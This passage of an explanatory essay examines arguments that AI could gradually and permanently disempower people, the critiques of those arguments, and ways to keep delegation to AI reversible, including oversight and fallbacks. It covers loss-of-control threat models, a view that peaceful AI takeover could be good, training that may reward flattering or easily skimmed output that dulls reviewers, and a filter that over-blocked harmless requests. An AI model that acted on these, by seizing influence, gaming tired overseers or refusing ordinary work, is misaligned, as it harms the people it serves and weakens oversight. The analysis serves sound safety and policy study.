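Even so, the country in this example has not lost control, because Parliament can still rewrite the tax law and spend several years training inspectors. Changing course would be very expensive, so the country is locked in, but heavy dependence can be reasonable, as with hospitals and electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a much higher bar for permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

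### Why the loss might be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why people might be unable to recover from disempowerment. The first is that a system that runs without people would not be limited by a need for them. Brutal regimes and economies have always relied on human workers and soldiers, which gave people some leverage and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs.

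People's means of correcting this would also weaken. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and a government with automated surveillance might break up a protest before it begins. A country that restricted AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that did not, and the most powerful states would then be those whose citizens had the least influence.

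People might not notice their loss of influence in time to act. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. Crime falls, services improve and the economy grows. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get food, land or energy, might come later or not at all.

The least certain part of the argument is that disempowerment would be permanent. No society has ever run without human labour, so there is no precedent to examine. The claim rests on the absence of the limits that stopped earlier disasters. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that people can still intervene.

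### A "state of vulnerability"

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry with a different argument. They define a "state of vulnerability" as one where an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once triggered. They compare it to a bomb that has its wires and explosives and lacks only a spark.

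The trigger is a malfunction, which may be misalignment (the system's goals differ from what people intended) or an ordinary fault. For example, when users asked GPT-3 about one rare string of characters, it explained the word "distribute" instead. Faults like this are hard to foresee, so Stix and colleagues think some danger would remain even if researchers solved misalignment.

Stix and colleagues, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect competition to wear down early caution, so that organisations gradually give AI systems more permissions and more sensitive jobs. Stix and colleagues think a loss of control is implausible without a malfunction, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen even if every system does exactly what its owner asked. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain.

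If a tax agency's AI system can freeze bank accounts and change tax records, one serious fault could do great damage in an afternoon. Even if the system never fails, people may gradually lose control of the agency.

Stix and colleagues call every deployment in a state of vulnerability "a roll of the dice" and think a loss of control is very likely eventually. A constant 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 40% over 50 years and 63% over a century. But if safeguards improved fast enough to halve that risk every year, the total would never exceed about 2%. Their conclusion depends on whether safety improves faster than permissions expand. They recommend holding off the danger with testing, monitoring, limits on permissions and emergency plans.

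### How far has delegation gone?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital. These are more useful here than counts of AI users, because a company whose whole staff uses AI to tidy up emails may not have delegated any decisions.

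In the cancer clinics and software companies described earlier, AI drafts the work and people still approve it, sometimes without much scrutiny. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a report suggesting that members of the UK House of Commons also use AI to draft speeches. These few cases can't show how common any of this is.

Sharma and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, measured one kind of delegation in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Using software that protects users' privacy, they rated the conversations for signs that they could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this situational disempowerment.

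Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to protect a forest from development and, short of time, asks an AI to write a comment for a public consultation. If the comment misstates the person's view, the person has been disempowered on that occasion, even though they could have written it themselves. Losing a skill is disempowering in this sense only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, for example, does not count.

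Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, users asked what to say to a partner, sent the AI's words, and later regretted it because the message "wasn't me". Even rare cases add up across many users. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If each had one conversation a week and 1 in 10,000 went badly wrong, there would be 80,000 such conversations a week, though nobody has shown that Claude's rates apply to ChatGPT.

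Two other findings bear on the gradual disempowerment argument:

- Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause is unclear. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.
- Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers have long used human ratings in training, so they may be rewarding behaviour that users would later regret. This is some support for the fourth premise, that AI can follow a bad incentive very effectively.

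The study mostly measures what a conversation could lead to, because researchers rarely see what a user does next, and it covers only individual consumers using one company's product. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest a link to larger institutions. They expect people working with AI to outcompete people working alone well before AI works by itself. If the people working with AI let it settle questions of value, an increasing amount of important work could stop reflecting what people care about. No study has yet tested this.

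### What experts expect

Anderson and Rainie (2026) also report a survey in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, the essay collection quoted earlier. Some 82% of respondents expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and 56% thought AI would then "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. While 53% expected people to be somewhat or very resilient, 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all. Loss of human agency was the main worry in the essays.

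These figures are weak evidence of what experts in general think. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, the centre invited more than 4,000 people between December 2025 and February 2026, and 386 answered at least one question. About 330 to 360 people answered each question. The sample was not random, and people could share the link. Of the 269 who gave a location, 62% were in North America. People with strong views on AI probably had more reason to reply. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, contributed an essay.

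The wording is a bigger problem. A respondent who expects AI to influence most decisions, as search engines arguably do already, would give the same answer as one who expects AI to control them, though only the second expects anything like disempowerment. The executive summary also mistakenly says that 13% expect the change in 20 to 30 years, when the option they chose was 10 to 20 years. The survey shows that many people who think about technology are worried, but it can't show how likely the worry is to come true.

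### Would people slow it down or resist?

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to remain in control and to spend a growing part of their work supervising AI.

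If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be slow, people will have more time to see problems and correct them. But a slow process can still do harm that is hard to undo, as the sinking of Bangladesh's polders did. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt their claim about supervision. It argues that AI work may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and that firms which insist on close oversight will lose business. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is more convincing in fields such as medicine and aviation, where the law can require every competitor to keep the same checks.

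Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that counteracts it, such as public anger and organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters contested the use of AI and demanded rules to protect their work. Jedlička points out that the workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier ones.

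He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong employment protections, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. Countries with such different institutions probably won't all follow the same path.

Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely. His examples are less reassuring about the outcome, since he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of people defending the AI industry because their jobs depend on it, which would add to lock-in. And resistance is most effective while employers still need the people who resist. If screenwriters had waited until studios could make films without them, their strike would have achieved little. This makes early resistance more valuable, but it doesn't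 refute Kulveit and colleagues' third premise.

### Would faithful AI and human ownership be enough?

The most detailed published critique is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, who describes it as very rough notes. He agrees that wages may disappear, but argues that the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. An AI system that faithfully represented them could invest their money and warn them of threats to their interests. People with money would still decide what AI makes, including films and news. On this view, a few people would become very powerful, which he considers a serious danger, but not everyone would be disempowered.

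Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response*, a comment thread about the critique, and some of his co-authors joined in. The exchange centers on three questions.

Kulveit argues that ownership may not last, because it is hard to own a fair slice of an economy that is changing radically. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of English landowners, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state willing to enforce it, though Davidson objects that it already depends on the state completely. One reply on Kulveit's behalf is that a worker who loses their savings can still earn, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer for most households, because they can fall back on work.

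The same reply notes that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter responds that these legal limits restrict AI systems at least as much, so the limits favour the few people allowed to invest, which supports Davidson.

Kulveit thinks that a government's AI systems would serve the institution, and that the officials nominally in charge would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally instead, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

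Kulveit gives the example of the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name. Earlier kings had a real say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today's king has neither power. One commenter replies that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded after a civil war and James II was overthrown. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that people would give up power without noticing.

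Davidson thinks that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could agree to avoid competition that would lose them power, especially if they had honest AI advisers. A co-author answers that some leaders might knowingly accept being rich for a century and then having their AI take over. Others would have to match them or fall behind. Leaders would also have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and no division is obviously fair.

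Davidson replies that they could instead hand over to AI that represents them. The co-author expects such AI to perform worse than less faithful rivals, so competition would discourage people from using it even if researchers knew how to build it. This disagreement about performance is probably the most important one, and it is empirical. Davidson's case is strong if faithful AI performs nearly as well as its rivals, but if it performs much worse, states would face the same problem as the freight broker.

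Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 companies sell advanced AI, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Cautious people hold back and fall behind. He still guesses that if AI reliably does what people intend, disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result. Both numbers are personal judgements, and the gap between them shows how little evidence there is to narrow the estimates.

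In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up essay, Kulveit complains that readers accept one part of the argument and then avoid the rest, or treat it as a familiar story under a new name. Davidson sees gradual disempowerment more as a useful way to look at other risks than as a separate risk. But he examines the economy, culture and the state, so the complaint doesn't rebut his argument.

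The two sides partly agree. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence while a small group of owners and officials keeps theirs. For a laid-off worker, it may matter little whether an AI system or a billionaire who owns one makes the decisions that shape their life. The difference matters more for whether people could regain their influence, since people have overthrown human rulers before.

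Matthew Barnett argues in a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical point of view. He notes that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But the aristocrats' power went to other humans, including the ancestors of most people alive today, so the comparison works only if AI systems have interests that matter morally or would use their power well.

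### Can people wait and respond?

Davidson's last objection is that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He argues that a sudden takeover may leave no chance to react, but gradual disempowerment would unfold in public over years. People could study it as it happened, with the help of increasingly capable AI, and they would have strong reasons to stop it.

This would be persuasive if changing course stayed equally difficult, but in the tax agency it gets harder every round. After the first round, the agency needs 2,000 more inspectors to manage without AI, and it has 1,000 experienced people to train them. After the third, it needs 9,800 more and has 200 people to train them, some of whom have never settled a large case. Evidence of harm would also be weakest in the first round, when the system is saving money and nobody has complained.

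## How can delegation to AI be kept reversible?

Each round of automation made it harder for the hypothetical tax agency to change course, and building walls creates the same difficulty for flood planners. The IPCC's 2022 *Summary for Policymakers* recommends flexible, long-term planning to avoid maladaptation. Earlier IPCC reports also favoured low-regret measures, which are worth their cost however the climate turns out. For example, clearing a town's blocked drains helps even if the rain gets no heavier.

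A hospital using AI takes a low-regret step when it stores its scans in a standard format that any doctor or supplier's software can open. The format is useful whether the AI works well, fails or is replaced by something better. Most decisions are harder. Flood planners try to delay expensive ones until they have to commit, and they work out in advance when that will be.

### Adaptation pathways on the Thames

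An adaptation pathway is a planned sequence of measures, with a condition for moving from each one to the next. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's 2012 plan for protecting London and the land downstream from tidal floods. The plan begins with maintaining and raising the existing walls. The agency left for later the decision on what would eventually replace or supplement the Thames Barrier, the gates that close the river to storm surges. To keep larger options open, such as a new barrier further downstream, it asked for land to be kept free for them.

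Every option has a limit, a water level above which it no longer protects the city well enough. The next option has a lead time, the years it takes to design, approve, fund and build it. The decision point is the date when the water is likely to reach the limit, minus the lead time.

Suppose the present defences can cope with another 40 centimetres of sea-level rise, and a new barrier takes 30 years to build. If the sea rises by 8 millimetres a year, it reaches the limit in 50 years, so the city has 20 years to decide. At 12 millimetres a year, it gets there in 33 years, and the city has only 3. Because the time left to decide depends so heavily on the rate of rise, the agency monitors sea level and the condition of the defences and reviews the plan periodically.

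These reviews have changed the dates. In 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upriver of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also said that the country must choose the long-term option by 2040 to have it working by 2070. Thirty years is realistic, since the present barrier began operating in 1982, 29 years after the flood that led to it.

For AI, the limit is the point at which people could no longer do the essential part of a job themselves, and the lead time is how long it would take to rebuild the staff and skills. The comparison is imperfect because planners have decades of warning about sea-level rise, while an AI system can stop working in an afternoon. An organisation therefore also needs a fallback that is ready at any moment.

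### Six questions before delegating

An organisation that is about to hand a task to AI can screen the decision with six questions. They are an inference from the climate literature, and nobody has tested them as a procedure:

1. What would we lose if the AI stopped tomorrow?
2. How long would it take to recover?
3. Who could still do the work unaided?
4. Who would bear the harm in the meantime?
5. Which alternative did we reject, and why?
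6. What sign would make us return some of the work to people?

Many tasks delegated to AI are easy to take back. An office that stopped using AI to take minutes would lose some convenience, but somebody could take notes at the next meeting. Planning for reversal is worth more effort when recovery would take months or years.

### A hospital that reads scans with AI

In an example with invented figures, a hospital receives 480 scans every working day, 300 of which can't wait two weeks. Its twelve doctors read 40 each. With an AI system that drafts the reports, each doctor can read 65 a day, so the hospital stops replacing doctors who retire and ends up with eight.

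What the hospital would lose with the system off depends on whether its eight doctors have kept up their unaided reading. Suppose that without practice they would slow to 30 scans a day, but half a day of unaided reading each week would keep them at 40.

| | 12 doctors, no AI | 8 doctors, AI, no practice | 8 doctors, AI, half a day's practice a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans a day, AI working | – | 520 | 500 |
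| Scans a day, AI off | 480 | 240 | 320 |
| Urgent scans unread each day, AI off | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Backlog after a two-week outage | 0 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

The practice takes about 1,500 hours of doctors' time a year. The doctors read real scans during practice, only more slowly, so most of that time isn't lost. The hospital reads 100 fewer scans a week, about a third of what one doctor reads with AI. Without any practice, it would need ten doctors instead of eight to cover the urgent scans, so in this example practice is a much cheaper safeguard.

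If the AI came back after two weeks, the eight practised doctors would have spare capacity for 20 scans a day and would need 16 weeks to clear the backlog. If it never came back, the hospital would need four more doctors. It might hire them within a year. But if nearby hospitals have made the same cuts, it may have to wait for new doctors to qualify, and specialist training in radiology takes about five years. Some specialties have very few doctors to hire from. Ehsan and colleagues put the number of radiation oncologists in the United States at about 5,000.

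To know who still has the skill, the hospital needs to count the doctors who have read a full list unaided in the past few months, not just those on the payroll, and measure how quickly and accurately they did it.

The hospital saves four salaries, but the harm falls on patients whose scans can wait. They join the queue, and some of them will turn out to have cancer. Patients with money can go to a private clinic, so the equity criteria that Reckien and colleagues use for climate measures are also relevant here.

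The hospital could have kept all twelve doctors and used the AI as a second check after each had reached a conclusion. That would have improved accuracy and kept everyone in practice, though it would have saved no money. But if the hospital already had four posts it couldn't fill, the realistic alternative was a growing queue, and adopting AI looks much better by comparison.

**What sign would trigger a return?** The eight doctors can cover the urgent scans if they average at least 37.5 a day unaided, so a lower average in the practice sessions should prompt more practice or hiring. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest another test, planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses one can then take a break, change duties or retrain.

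Growth in demand also limits how long the hospital could go back to reading urgent scans without AI. If the number of scans rises by 3% a year, the urgent ones will exceed what eight doctors can read unaided after about 2.2 years. If hiring takes a year, the hospital has to start hiring within about 14 months. If it has to train new doctors for five years, it needed to start almost three years before it installed the system.

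The half-day is the least certain number in the example, because nobody knows how much practice a radiologist needs to stay skilled. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that regular unaided work may not be enough.

### Keeping a skill that machines have taken over

Airlines have dealt with this problem the longest. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. In 2016 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it is hard to judge what the guidance achieved.

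Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, varied how much automation 16 airline pilots had in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

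Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and recent practice was strongly related to how precisely they flew. The pilots were not randomly assigned to practise more or less, so other differences between them may explain part of this. Both studies still suggest that the hospital's drills should include deciding what to look for and noticing that something is wrong, because these abilities may fade before the routine ones.

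The US Navy stopped requiring its officers to navigate by the sun and stars once satellite navigation had become dependable. The Naval Academy resumed lessons in 2015, amid concern that an enemy could jam the satellite signals or attack ships' computers. The first students got only a few hours of instruction, which is enough to introduce the method but hardly enough to make anyone good at it. Published evidence of how well naval officers can now navigate this way is hard to find.

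The Navy could easily restart the lessons because other people had kept the skill. International standards for merchant ships' officers still included celestial navigation, so teachers, textbooks and sextants were available. Similarly, in the hospital example, a few teaching hospitals could go on training doctors to read scans unaided. A health ministry could fund that for much less than it would cost to have every hospital do it.

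### Exit plans and oversight in EU law

Since 17 January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan for losing any outside technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. A firm must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify another supplier or a way to do the work in-house, and its contract must require the current supplier to keep the service going during a transition period. DORA defines technology services broadly enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet.

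This covers much of the second and fifth screening questions. It covers less of the third, because a bank can comply by arranging another AI supplier, which would not help if every AI supplier became unavailable or unsafe to use.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust automated advice too much, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

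These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which would normally include medical devices.

Being able to stop an AI system is different from being able to carry on without it. The hospital could have a well-trained overseer who can stop the system and still have nobody to read the next morning's scans. Mitchell and colleagues raise a related problem: governance rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

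### When suppliers cut access in 2026

Four cases from 2026 show how much warning customers of AI companies can expect.

In the most abrupt one, customers got no warning. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Access returned on 1 July. The models had been out for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's older models kept working. But the interruption lasted 19 days, longer than the hospital had planned for. Fable 5 also came back with a filter that blocked harmless requests more often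 during routine programming, so even a temporary suspension can leave customers with a somewhat different product.

Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers, got more notice of its planned cutoff. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it would stop supplying it with models on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, which came to 76 days.

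OpenAI did not go through with the cut. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, with stronger protections on how customers may use them (Reuters, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

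A Cursor co-founder said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He had an interest in playing down the effect of losing them, but users could also switch to other companies' models inside the same tool. Those who wanted to stay with OpenAI could connect their own paid account, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) notes that this would not have restored features such as autocomplete and background agents. A fallback can therefore look complete and still lack features that people use all day.

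The Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic after a dispute over the company's limits on the military use of its AI. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to move its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Most other agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that the Pentagon got longer because the technology was already part of military platforms.

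The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline to stop using Claude and confirmed only in early October that it had done so. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays BBC reporting, describes how Claude had become part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. A former defence official, Lauren Kahn, said the delay showed that such tools are hard to remove once they are integrated. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing the model takes minutes, but retraining people who have learned to rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon has not said why it was late, and the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's order, may have contributed to the delay as much as the software did. Still, the Pentagon needed more than seven months, even though it is a very large customer and had contracts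 with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

Users usually lose access to a model because its maker retires it. OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would stop working for software developers on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that requests to the old models will return an error instead of going to a newer one. Versions that customers have trained on their own data stop working the same day. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text.

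The notice in these cases ranged from none to six months. A bank or software company could plausibly switch suppliers in six months, but the hospital could not train a radiologist in that time. The four cases are good evidence that dependence on a particular supplier is manageable, at least while several strong suppliers compete. Because the substitute was another AI model each time, they provide almost no evidence about what happens when people have to take the work back.

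### Costs, and overseers who stop seeing

After two years of 3% growth, the hospital would receive 509 scans a day. It can read 500 with the practice sessions and 520 without them, so cancelling them would be the easiest way to keep up. A rival that never held practice sessions would look more efficient until its AI system failed. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure, and one hospital can't do much about it. A regulator could reduce it by requiring every hospital to hold the same practice sessions, much as aviation authorities make every airline test its pilots regularly.

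Keeping people formally in charge costs less, but it may not work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are for the rare moments when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for approval, so people eventually approve without looking.

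Approvals may also affect the AI, because developers often treat them as a sign that the agent did well and use them in evaluation or training. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility. Their position paper contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence on agents comes from self-reports, so the evidence on how much supervision wears people down is as unsettled as the evidence on doctors.

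Their remedies include rotating reviewers between assisted and unassisted work, and barring people from reviewing output they benefit from approving. Planted errors and enforced breaks work even when the reviewer's judgement has already declined. Another remedy, software that times how long each person spends on a review, is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the records in appraisals. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a page open and look away. Ehsan and colleagues partly addressed the surveillance problem in the cancer clinics by letting only clinicians see the logs of who had changed a plan and why, and by keeping the logs out of performance measures.

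Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like AI systems less when the design curbs overreliance. A supplier that adds a compulsory pause before each approval therefore risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A hospital that chooses software by asking its staff which they prefer may end up with the version that protects their skills least. Employers could avoid this by buying only software that includes the pause, but they would have to accept slower work.

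The effort of supervising AI may be temporary, because users may adapt to it as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that they have to authorise while it works. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents. Better AI may also need no supervision for some tasks. A fallback would still matter, because reliable systems can become unavailable, as Fable 5 did one Friday evening when most of its users had no complaint about its safety.
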